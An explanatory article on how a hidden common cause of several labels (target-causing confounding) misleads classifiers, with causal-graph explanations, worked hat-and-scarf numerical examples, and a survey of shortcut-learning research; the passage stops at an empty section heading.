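# How a hidden common cause of several labels misleads classifiers, and what modelling the labels jointly changes

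## Labels as causes, hidden common causes and two kinds of classifier

In machine learning, a target-causing confounder is a hidden variable that causes several labels of an input without causing the input. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as photographs or texts. It can do well on data that resemble its training examples but badly on data from elsewhere. One possible reason is that a hidden common cause of the labels has changed.

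Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, introduced the term with an example about clothing. Each photograph shows a person indoors and has two labels, one for whether the person wears a hat and one for whether they wear a scarf. The season influences both labels, because people combine clothes according to the weather. It affects the photograph only through the hat and scarf, since an indoor scene contains no snow or bare trees. In a training set that covers the whole year, a clearly visible scarf suggests winter, and winter makes a hat more likely. The scarf is therefore evidence for a hat, even when the top of the head is in shadow, and a classifier trained to predict hats can learn to use it. When all the photographs come from one season, a scarf is no longer evidence for a hat, and a classifier that still relies on it can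 be misled. Makino and colleagues call the example contrived, but it has all the elements of the general problem.

Here x is the photograph, y is the hat label, y′ is the scarf label and u is the season. The hat is the main label, which the classifier has to predict. The scarf is an auxiliary label, which is recorded for the training photographs but missing later. The season is the target-causing confounder, or shared cause for short.

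### Causal graphs and blocked paths

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. The season example has four arrows: u → y, u → y′, y → x and y′ → x. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, points out that whoever draws such a graph makes a claim by leaving an arrow out as much as by including one. Here the missing arrow from u to x means that the season affects the photograph only through the clothes, and the missing arrow between y and y′ means that putting on a hat does not make anyone put on a scarf.

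An arrow describes what would happen if somebody changed a variable, which is different from what one can infer by observing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. Similarly, seeing a hat in data from the whole year raises the probability of a scarf, but handing somebody a hat does not.

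A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path can make the variables at its ends statistically dependent. Whether it does depends on how the arrows meet along it and on which variables we condition on, meaning hold at a known value.

- **Chain** (u → y → x). The season is informative about the photograph because it affects the hat. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path: for someone who already knows about the hat, the season adds nothing by this route.
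- **Fork** (y ← u → y′). Hat and scarf are dependent because they have a common cause. Conditioning on that cause blocks the path. Among photographs from a single season, the hat is no longer evidence about the scarf.
- **Collider** (y → x ← y′). Two arrows meet head to head. This path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on the middle variable, or on anything that the middle variable causes, opens it.

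The collider is the least intuitive of these. *Inferring cellular networks*, a review of methods for working out how genes regulate each other, gives the example of a gene that is active only when exactly one of its two regulators is active. The regulators may be independent of each other, yet if the gene and the first regulator are both active, the second must be inactive. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) gives the usual name for this effect, "explaining away". Once a common effect is known, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely.

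Two variables are d-separated (the d stands for "directional") when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given the conditioning variables. A single open path makes them dependent unless influences along different paths cancel exactly.

Makino and colleagues suspect that a collider explains a well-known puzzle in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best classifiers did worse on the new set than on the original. The researchers had matched the two sets on the share of crowdworkers who judged that an image and its label belonged together. That share depends on both the image and the label, so matching on it means conditioning on a collider, which can create a link between image and label that exists only in the selected data. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation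 in Domain Generalization*, also distinguish spurious correlations that come from a common cause, as in the season example, from those that come from conditioning on a common effect. They argue that the second kind better describes what happens when a classifier is used in unfamiliar environments.

### The backdoor path

Backdoor paths come from the study of treatments and outcomes. Bulbulia defines one as a path between the treatment and the outcome that contains an arrow pointing into the treatment. If the hat is the treatment and the photograph is the outcome, the arrow y → x represents the causal effect, which is the change a hat makes to the pixels. The other path, y ← u → y′ → x, starts with an arrow into y, so it is a backdoor path.

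This path has a fork at u and a chain at y′ but no collider, so it is open unless someone conditions on the season or the scarf. Nobody recorded the season, and the scarf label is missing when the classifier is in use, so hat and photograph are dependent for two reasons. Hats change pixels, and they also tend to occur alongside scarves, which change pixels too. The second dependence is spurious because it runs along a non-causal path, and it can change when the season changes.

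*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) describes the same pattern in photographs of cows and camels, where the country is a hidden common cause of the animal and the landscape. A photograph from Switzerland is more likely to contain a cow and more likely to contain a green pasture. A classifier that relies on the pasture may fail on a cow in a desert. In the paper's set-up, the landscape describes the environment and is not a prediction target, but it could serve as an auxiliary label if annotators had recorded it for every image.

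Conditioning on an extra recorded variable can help or hurt, depending on where the variable sits in the causal graph. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, show that controlling for a common cause of treatment and outcome closes the backdoor path, whereas controlling for a collider can open a path that was harmless before.

### Predicting causes from effects

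In the season graph the arrows run from the labels to the photograph, but the classifier predicts a label from the photograph. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this anticausal prediction and illustrate it with handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces a hand movement that produces the image, so the label is a cause of the pixels. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, say that most machine learning tasks are of this type.

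Prediction can also run from cause to effect. Schölkopf and colleagues mention predicting from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice it, meaning which pieces it will cut out and which it will join. The input sequence is the cause, and the cell's machinery turns it into the output.

The direction matters under the assumption that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. If so, p(effect | cause) can stay the same while p(cause) changes. p(cause | effect) is not stable in this way, because it depends on both. Schölkopf and colleagues give a small example in which x equals y plus some noise, and both y and the noise are uniformly distributed. The average x for a given y follows a straight line, but the best guess for y given x follows a line that bends. If the noise has a narrower range than y, this guess rises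 one for one with x in the middle of the range, but only half as fast near the ends, where some of the values of y that the noise would allow fall outside y's range. A different distribution of y produces a different curve, even if the noise stays the same.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

There are two ways to build a classifier for such a problem. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, directly from examples. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable each input is for each label, together with the label frequencies p(y), and obtains the label probability from Bayes' rule:

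p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

For anticausal problems, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend the second way in general, since it keeps the stable mechanism apart from the label frequencies.

Suppose a classifier has to tell sevens from ones using only whether a short stroke crosses the stem. In this invented example, 60 percent of sevens and 10 percent of ones have the stroke. The training set holds 500 of each digit, so 300 sevens and 50 ones have the stroke, and the probability that a digit with a stroke is a seven is 300/350, or about 86 percent. The classifier is then used on 1,000 digits, of which only 100 are sevens. People write each digit the same way as before, so 60 sevens and 90 ones have the stroke. The probability of a seven given a stroke is now 60/150, or 40 percent, so the best answer for a digit with a stroke changes from "seven" to "one".

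A discriminative classifier that learned the figure of 86 percent will keep giving it. A generative classifier has stored the 60 and the 10 percent separately, and it gives the right answer once someone replaces the old label frequencies with the new ones. Until then, it also gives 86 percent. The same information can correct the discriminative classifier's odds of 6 to 1. Multiplying them by the ratio of the new odds of a seven (1 to 9) to the old (1 to 1) gives 6 to 9, which is again 40 percent. In this example, both classifiers need the new label frequencies to give the correct answer, and both can use them.

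### Several labels for one input

Many datasets record several labels per input, such as all the garments in a photograph, and multi-label learning trains a classifier to predict them. Multitask learning is the broader term for training on several prediction tasks together, usually with one network that shares most of its parameters among them. Sharing parameters saves computation and sometimes improves accuracy. Some researchers care about all the tasks equally, while others, including Makino and colleagues, care about one main label and use the rest to help with training.

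The usual multitask method assumes that the labels are independent given the input:

p(y, y′ | x) = p(y | x) p(y′ | x)

The reason for the assumption is practical. Nine yes-or-no labels have 512 possible combinations, and each additional label doubles that number, but under the assumption a network needs only one output per label. The assumption also means that the best guess for the hat is the value of y with the highest p(y | x), so the scarf plays no explicit part in the prediction, even if the network trained on it.

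The assumption would be correct if the photograph were a common cause of the two labels, since conditioning on the middle of a fork blocks it. In the season graph, the assumption generally fails for two reasons. First, the photograph does not fully determine the season, so the fork at u remains open. Second, the photograph is a collider between the labels, so conditioning on it opens the path y → x ← y′. For example, a patch of wool near someone's ear could belong to a hat or a scarf, and learning that the person wears a scarf makes a hat less necessary to explain the wool.

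The alternative is to treat each combination of labels as a separate class. A joint discriminative classifier does this by estimating p(y, y′ | x), with four classes for hat and scarf. A generative classifier can do it by modelling the joint likelihood p(x | y, y′), the probability of the photograph given both labels.

### Target shift

When the season changes, the frequencies of hats and scarves change with it, while a person in a hat and a scarf looks the same as before. The graph expresses this by splitting the distribution of the observed variables into two factors:

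p(x, y, y′) = p(x | y, y′) p(y, y′), where p(y, y′) = Σ p(y | u) p(y′ | u) p(u), summed over the values of u

The season appears only in the second factor, the joint label frequencies. In target shift, p(y, y′) changes between training and use while p(x | y, y′) stays the same. Since u is not observed, Makino and colleagues use target shift as the observable sign of a change in u.

It matters that the definition refers to the labels jointly. Suppose that in each of two collections half the people wear hats and half wear scarves, but the two always go together in the first collection and never in the second. Counting only hats, or only scarves, would show no difference between the collections. But the typical photograph of a person in a hat looks very different in the second collection because the person isn't wearing a scarf.

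Covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y | x) the same. One would expect this in the splicing task, where another species has different sequences but may well have the same splicing machinery. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a classifier may still need adjusting, because one trained on limited data may fit poorly in regions where there were few training examples. Target shift also changes the mix of photographs, so the inputs alone do not show which kind of shift has taken place. Unlike covariate shift, it changes p(y | x) too, as it did with the sevens and ones.

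### Origins of the idea

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues contrasted causal and anticausal prediction for a single cause and a single effect, explicitly assuming that no hidden variable influenced both. They also described the case where only the label frequencies change, using the older name prior probability shift. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues defined target shift for one label as a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. They distinguished it from conditional shift, in which p(x | y) changes and p(y) does not (for example, when a new camera renders every hat differently), and from a generalized form in which both change. One of their remedies was to reweight the training examples to resemble the new data.

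Makino and colleagues applied these ideas to multitask learning in 2022. They coined the term "target-causing confounder" and proposed generative multitask learning (GMTL), a prediction rule that discounts the joint label frequencies. They say that Subbaswamy and colleagues had already assumed the same causal graph in 2019, in work on predictors that keep working when the data change, as had Makar and colleagues, who reweighted training examples using an auxiliary label.

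## How a shared cause links the input to each label

In the season example, the hat label y is connected to the photograph x by the causal path y → x and by the backdoor path y ← u → y′ → x. The backdoor path stays open because the scarf label y′ is missing when the classifier is in use. How much this path contributes depends on how often each season occurs.

### Seeing a hat and putting one on

Take all the photographs of people in hats. Some of these people also wear scarves and some don't, so the distribution of the photographs is an average over the two cases:

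p(x | y) = Σ p(x | y, y′) p(y′ | y), summed over the values of y′

The first factor describes what people look like in given clothes. The second is the share of hat wearers who do or do not wear a scarf, and it depends on the season:

p(y′ | y) = Σ p(y′ | u) p(u | y), summed over the values of u, where p(u | y) = p(y | u) p(u) / p(y)

This step uses the assumption that hats and scarves are independent within a season. Since p(u) appears in the second formula, changing the mix of seasons generally changes p(x | y). That can happen even if people dress for each season as before and the garments look the same.

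Putting a hat on somebody is a different matter. The usual notation for setting a variable by intervention is do(y). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, represent an intervention by deleting every arrow that points into the variable. Here that means deleting u → y, because the season no longer decides who wears a hat. Scarves are as common as they were, and clothes affect the photograph in the same way, but the hat now carries no information about the scarf. The average therefore uses the overall frequency of scarves:

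p(x | do(y)) = Σ p(x | y, y′) p(y′), summed over the values of y′

The two formulas differ only in their weights, p(y′ | y) in the first and p(y′) in the second. *The Effects of Interventions* derives the same expression for a medical study whose graph has the same shape. Socioeconomic status influences both a patient's body weight and the decision to take a drug, and body weight influences recovery. Even if nobody recorded socioeconomic status, researchers can find the effect of the drug by comparing patients of the same body weight and then averaging the results over the distribution of body weight in the whole population.

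In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) prove the middle step for images whose attributes have common causes but do not affect one another. Setting one attribute leaves the others at their overall frequencies, so p(y′ | do(y)) = p(y′). Reddy and colleagues use the gap between p(y′ | y) and p(y′ | do(y)) to measure how strongly two attributes are confounded.

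### What stays the same when the season changes

The factor that the two formulas share, p(x | y, y′), stays the same when the proportion of winter photographs changes. The interventional formula as a whole also changes, because p(y′) depends on the season. More winter photographs mean more scarves, whether or not people wear hats.

The graph shows why. Only two paths lead from the season to the photograph, u → y → x and u → y′ → x. Both are chains, with the hat in the middle of one and the scarf in the middle of the other, so conditioning on both labels separates x from u:

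p(x | y, y′, u) = p(x | y, y′)

If we know about both the hat and the scarf, the season adds no information about the photograph. If we condition on the hat alone, the path from the season to the photograph through the scarf stays open.

When labels share a cause and the analysis leaves one of them out, p(x | y) can change too, which violates the usual single-label assumption that it stays fixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes that assumption for texts whose wording depends on the writer's sentiment. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, use the same graph, with the hospital where a patient was examined as an example of u. They note that the assumption fails for the main label alone but holds for the pair of labels, which they treat as a single "meta-label". It holds for the pair only if u does not affect x directly. The hidden subgroups in *Adapting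 to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) do not meet this condition, because they influence all the observed data.

### A numerical example

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, half from winter and half from summer. In winter, 80 percent of people wear a hat and 80 percent wear a scarf. In summer, both figures are 20 percent. Within each season, the two choices are independent.

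| | Winter | Summer | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Hat only | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Scarf only | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Neither | 20 | 320 | 340 |

The joint label frequencies are therefore 0.34 for both a hat and a scarf, 0.34 for neither, 0.16 for only a hat and 0.16 for only a scarf. Of the 500 people in hats, 340 wear a scarf, so P(scarf | hat) is 0.68. P(scarf | no hat) is 0.32.

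Now suppose that a visual cue for a scarf, such as a strip of knitted fabric below the chin, appears in 90 percent of the photographs with a scarf and 10 percent of those without, and that the hat has no effect on it. Among the 500 people in hats, the cue appears in 306 of the 340 photographs with a scarf and 16 of the 160 without, for a total of 322, or 64.4 percent. Among the people without hats, it appears in 144 photographs with a scarf and 34 without, or 35.6 percent.

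If someone put a hat on all 1,000 people, half of them would still be wearing scarves, and the cue would appear in 50 percent of the photographs. It would also appear in 50 percent if someone took every hat away, so the whole difference of 28.8 percentage points is spurious. Within this collection, a classifier can still predict hats better by learning the cue, because 322 of the 500 photographs with the cue show a hat. That is 64.4 percent, compared with 50 percent of all the photographs.

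The association with hats weakens at each step of the backdoor path. Of the photographs with hats, 80 percent were taken in winter, compared with 20 percent of those without, a gap of 60 points. The gap is 36 points for scarves and 28.8 for the cue, because each step multiplies it by the strength of the next link (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288). *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), a paper on explaining the predictions of text classifiers, contains a similar example in which every link holds 90 percent of the time. The probability that the variables at the two ends match falls from 0.9 after one link to 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three. A long backdoor path therefore needs strong links to have much effect on the input.

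Reddy and colleagues propose a measure of confounding that equals twice the mutual information between the two attributes. Mutual information is the average amount that knowing one attribute reveals about the other. For these hats and scarves, the measure is about 0.19 bits. If half the people still wore each garment but everyone wore both or neither, it would be 2 bits.

Reweighting the photographs also gives the interventional figure of 50 percent, without changing who wears a hat. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define an "unconfounded distribution", in which each label is as common as before but the two are independent. Here, that would mean 250 photographs of each combination of labels. To match this distribution, one gives each photograph in the two large groups a weight of 250/340, or about 0.74, and each one in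 the two mixed groups a weight of 250/160, or about 1.56. In the reweighted collection, the cue appears in half the photographs with hats and half of those without.

### Changing the mix of seasons

In the table below, the garments and the cue are the same as before, and only the way people come to wear the garments changes. The last column shows how often the cue appears when an intervention determines who wears the hat.

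| Photographs | People in hats | Cue, with hat | Cue, without hat | Cue, hat set by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half winter, half summer | 50% | 64.4% | 35.6% | 50% |
| 80% winter, 20% summer | 68% | 71.2% | 50% | 64.4% |
| All winter | 80% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Mild season | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Free hat or free scarf | 50% | 35.6% | 64.4% | 50% |

In the mild season, each person wears a hat with probability 0.5 and a scarf with probability 0.5, independently. Hats are as common as in the original collection, but the cue is no longer linked to the hat.

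The link also disappears when all the photographs are from winter, because the season no longer varies. But hats also become more common. Using the figures from the original collection would give a photograph without the cue a 35.6 percent chance of showing a hat, when the correct figure is now 80 percent. The error comes partly from the lost link and partly from the new frequency of hats. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, separate the two problems by considering only shifts that leave the frequency of the main label unchanged, as do Makar and colleagues. This includes the mild season but excludes the all-winter collection.

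No mix of winter and summer can reverse the link. If w is the share of winter photographs, then

P(hat and scarf) − P(hat) P(scarf) = w(1 − w) × 0.6 × 0.6

The left-hand side is the covariance of the two labels, which is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Each 0.6 on the right is the difference in one garment's frequency between winter and summer. The product w(1 − w) is never negative. It is zero when all the photographs come from one season and largest when the seasons are equally common. The original collection therefore has the largest covariance that any mix of these two seasons can produce.

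A reversal requires a cause that makes one garment more common and the other less common. Suppose that in a mild season a shop gives half the people a free hat and the other half a free scarf. Each person independently wears the gift with probability 0.8 and the other garment with probability 0.2. The proportion wearing both garments is then 0.16, the proportion wearing neither is 0.16, and the proportions wearing only a hat and only a scarf are 0.34 each, which gives the last row of the table. The gift is also a target-causing confounder because it affects the photograph only through the clothes, but here a scarf cue is evidence against a hat.

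### Dependence that the photograph creates

The labels can also become dependent without any shared cause, because the photograph is a collider between them. Suppose that in the mild season, when hats and scarves are independent, a photograph is so blurred that it shows only some wool around the person's head or neck. This rules out the case of neither garment and leaves three equally likely combinations, two of which include a hat. The probability of a hat is therefore two-thirds, but it falls to one-half if we learn that the person wears a scarf and rises to 1 if we learn that they don't. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives the same calculation with two coins, which are independent until we learn that at least one of them shows tails.

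In the original collection, the season makes a scarf evidence for a hat, while the wool makes it evidence against one. Of the 660 people with at least one garment, 500 wear a hat, so the probability of a hat given wool is about 76 percent. It is 68 percent for those who wear a scarf and 100 percent for those who don't. The wool has the stronger effect here, but the season reduces the gap from 50 points to 32.

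The collider has this effect only if some part of the input depends on both labels together. Veitch and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews, where the labels are the star rating and the genre. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, his name in a review makes rating and genre dependent. Rating and genre may also have a common cause, for instance if fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do.

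The scarf cue depends only on the scarf, so it creates no dependence between scarves and hats, and it doesn't remove the dependence that comes from the season. Among the original photographs that show the cue, 68 percent of people with scarves wear a hat, compared with 32 percent of those without, the same percentages as in the whole collection.

How often labels occur together in a dataset does not show whether they are independent given the input. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, distinguish marginal dependence, which holds across a whole dataset, from conditional dependence, which holds for a given input, and show that neither implies the other. In one of their examples, the labels all have the same probability, which depends on the input, and each label is drawn separately. The labels are therefore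 independent given the input, yet they agree on almost every example in the dataset when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In another, two labels are independent across the dataset, but a yes-or-no feature shows whether they are equal, so the feature and one label together determine the other.

If a photograph clearly shows whether a person wears a hat, learning whether they also wear a scarf cannot change the answer. The independence assumption can therefore fail only for photographs that leave some doubt about both garments.

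## Why training to predict a label from the input captures the link

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each training photograph, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 1 bit, and 90 percent gives a loss of 0.15 bits.

Consider all the photographs that look the same to the classifier. If a share p(y | x) of them have the label y, and the classifier gives that label the probability q(y | x), the average loss is

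−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)], summed over the values of y

The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true frequencies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss therefore moves q towards p(y | x) in the training collection, including any link there between scarves and hats.

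### A calculation with two cues

In the original collection of 1,000 photographs, the scarf cue appears in 64.4 percent of those with a hat and 35.6 percent of those without. We now add a hat cue, such as a dark shape above the forehead, that appears in 60 percent of the photographs with a hat and 40 percent of those without, whether or not the person wears a scarf. The expected numbers of photographs are as follows.

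| Cues in the photograph | With hat | Without hat | Probability of a hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 193 | 71 | 73% |
| Hat cue only | 107 | 129 | 45% |
| Scarf cue only | 129 | 107 | 55% |
| Neither | 71 | 193 | 27% |

The best guess is "hat" whenever the scarf cue is present and "no hat" whenever it is absent. When the two cues disagree, following the scarf cue gives the right answer only 55 percent of the time. The best classifier for this collection therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses only the scarf cue, and it classifies 64.4 percent of the photographs correctly.

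The next table shows what happens when we apply this classifier, with its probabilities fixed, to two of the other collections from the previous section. Hats and scarves are independent in the mild season, and their correlation is reversed in the shop example.

| Collection | Accuracy, both cues | Accuracy, hat cue only | Loss, both cues | Loss, hat cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 64.4% | 60% | 0.91 bits | 0.97 bits |
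| Mild season | 50% | 60% | 1.03 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Free hat or free scarf | 35.6% | 60% | 1.15 bits | 0.97 bits |

A classifier that always predicted 50 percent would have a loss of 1 bit, so in the last two collections the trained classifier does worse than one that ignores the photographs. A test set drawn from the training collection would not reveal this, because there the classifier with both cues has higher accuracy and lower loss.

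### How far the other label can move the prediction

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for two labels, y and y′, whose correlation depends on a hidden confounder. Each label is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the two agree with probability m. The input has two parts, f and f′, each a list of numbers. f follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on μ when y = 1 and on −μ when y = −1, with variance σ² in every direction. f′ depends on y′ in the same way, with centre μ′ and variance σ′². In the season example, f would be the region around the head and f′ the region around the neck.

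For a given f, the density p(f | y) is proportional to e^(ys), where s = μ·f/σ², because the other factors in the Gaussian formula are the same for both values of y. On its own, f therefore gives log-odds of 2s that y = 1. Likewise, f′ gives log-odds of 2z that y′ = 1, where z = μ′·f′/σ′².

The second part is informative about y only through y′, so its probability given y is an average over the two values of y′:

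p(f′ | y = 1) ∝ m e^z + (1 − m) e^−z

p(f′ | y = −1) ∝ m e^−z + (1 − m) e^z

Since f and f′ are independent given the labels, their contributions to the log-odds add up. Given the whole input, the log-odds that y = 1 are

2s + log [(m e^z + (1 − m) e^−z) / (m e^−z + (1 − m) e^z)]

The printed proof inverts this fraction in its last steps, which would make evidence for a label count against that label, but the error does not affect the conclusion.

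When m = 0.5, the numerator and denominator are equal and the second term is zero. For any other m, the term depends on f′, so the ideal classifier for y uses the part of the input that belongs to the other label. If m is above 0.5, the term rises with z, levelling off at log(m/(1 − m)) for strongly positive z and at −log(m/(1 − m)) for strongly negative z. Its size therefore never exceeds |log(m/(1 − m))|, the shift from knowing the other label for certain. Near z = 0, the term is approximately 2z multiplied by 2m − 1, so weak evidence about the other label counts for less.

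In the season example, hat and scarf agree in 68 percent of the photographs, so m = 0.68. The scarf cue gives odds of 9 to 1 for a scarf, which the formula converts to odds of 1.81 to 1 for a hat, the same as the earlier ratio of 64.4 to 35.6. Even a photograph that left no doubt about the scarf would contribute odds of only 68 to 32 for a hat, or about 2.1 to 1.

Because of this limit, nothing around the neck can reverse the decision if the region around the head gives a hat a probability above 68 percent or below 32 percent. In a clear photograph where the head region alone gives a hat 99 percent, the final probability would be between 97.9 and 99.5 percent, depending on the scarf. In a blurred one where it gives 60 percent, the final probability could be anywhere from 41 to 76 percent. The ideal classifier thus relies on the link mainly where the photograph is ambiguous about the hat,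 so a change of season would do it little harm if every photograph were clear.

### Finite data and penalties on large weights

When the two labels are independent, the ideal classifier ignores f′, but Hu and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on limited data will still give f′ some weight. This is because, in any finite sample, f′ correlates slightly by chance with the errors that remain after predicting from f.

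Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, examine when such errors become systematic. They study a numerical label that depends only on a core feature, which is correlated with a spurious one. Ordinary linear regression gives the spurious feature no influence on average across training sets. But if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, splitting the weight between the two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one, so the model relies on the spurious feature too.

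They also prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases spurious reliance. Anyone who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore accept some reliance. A model can also behave as if it had a penalty that nobody added. For example, linear regression on randomly generated features, with more parameters than it needs, behaves like ordinary linear regression with an additional penalty.

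Collecting more data removes accidental correlations but not the link. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of the description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the total loss on the examples, so a more complicated model shortens it only if there are enough examples for the reduction in loss to exceed the extra bits. In the season example, ignoring the scarf cue adds about 0.058 bits of loss per photograph. If the rule that uses both cues took 100 bits more to describe than the rule that uses only the hat cue, it would give the shorter total description once there were more than about 1,700 photographs.

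Marty and colleagues conclude that more data can help or hurt. At first, more data makes it worthwhile to learn a reliable but complicated feature instead of a simple shortcut. Beyond some point, it also makes it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are specific to the training environments. The researchers observed similar transitions in networks trained on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks.

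### Features that are easy to learn

Classifiers also give some features more weight than is optimal because those features are easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) that some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal, so they measure only the excess over the optimal classifier. In their artificial data, a core feature indicates the correct label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut feature does so less often, but the shortcut has a larger scale in the input. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied mainly on the shortcut. The excess reliance was small in linear models, appeared with a single layer of nonlinear units and grew with the number of layers.

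The same thing happened with images in which the colours of a circle and a square encoded the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less accurately than the smaller shape's. By analogy, a bulky scarf might influence a hat classifier more than its correlation with hats would justify.

A classifier can rely too heavily on a secondary feature even when the main feature fully determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one input always equalled the label. A second input matched the label 90 percent of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 others were pure noise. The ideal classifier would use only the first. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them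 correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40 percent on data where the second input matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

Puli and colleagues trace this to training that continues after every example is classified correctly. The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, and gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that classify every training example with a given margin. A weight on the large input changes the output ten times as much as the same weight on the reliable one. The model can then memorise the hundred or so exceptions from their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. This may also explain why Hermann and colleagues saw little excess in linear models, since their data had no noise dimensions that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

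Margins are only part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of which share the shortcut. They prove that features of the larger clusters can still dominate when the loss discourages large margins. The cause is the variation within clusters. Suppose two clusters, one from each class, lie at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and contain 90 and 10 percent of the examples. If the variance within clusters is 1, their formula gives the larger cluster's feature about five times the weight of the smaller one's. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are nearly equal.

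### What gets learned first

Gradient training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the model starts learning features that reduce the loss quickly before others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with a core feature that is always right and a spurious one that agrees with the label with probability α: the spurious feature dominates early learning when its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature. The scarf cue is right about hats 64.4 percent of the time, so 2α − 1 is 0.288. To dominate early learning, the cue would have to be about three and a half times as strong as a fully reliable hat feature.

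LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where the true rule is harder to learn than the shortcut. Every input coordinate is 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if the first two differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these coordinates helps predict the label without the other. A third coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how the weights of a network with one hidden layer change under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method.

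The network learns the third coordinate first because that coordinate is useful by itself. It soon classifies most examples with high confidence, and those examples then have little effect on the weights. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the true rule never outweighs the shortcut in the network's predictions. After training on roughly as much data as it would need to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent, the network is right on almost all the examples that fit the shortcut and wrong on almost all the others.

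That theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In simulations with larger values of λ, the network eventually learned the rule but kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. In the simplified calculation, a neuron that has learned only the shortcut settles at log-odds of log((1 − λ)/λ). Since the shortcut and the label agree with probability 1 − λ, this equals the limit log(m/(1 − m)) from Hu and colleagues' result. This weight would be correct if the shortcut were the only evidence, so the neuron's error is that it has not yet learned the rule.

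The rule then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 when 10 percent of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1 percent are. In the season collection, 32 percent of people wear one garment without the other, so exceptions are common. The more strongly a shared cause links two labels, the closer the case is to the one in the theorem.

How much a network relies on a misleading feature also depends on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, a widely used alternative, on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch that reveals the class. When the patches in the test images had the opposite colour, networks trained with Adam did better because they relied more on the digits. But in a similar experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD did better than a newer method called Muon when the misleading pixel was faint, and worse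 when it was bright. SGD concentrated on whichever feature was more prominent, while Muon learned both at once.

### Do trained models use the link in practice?

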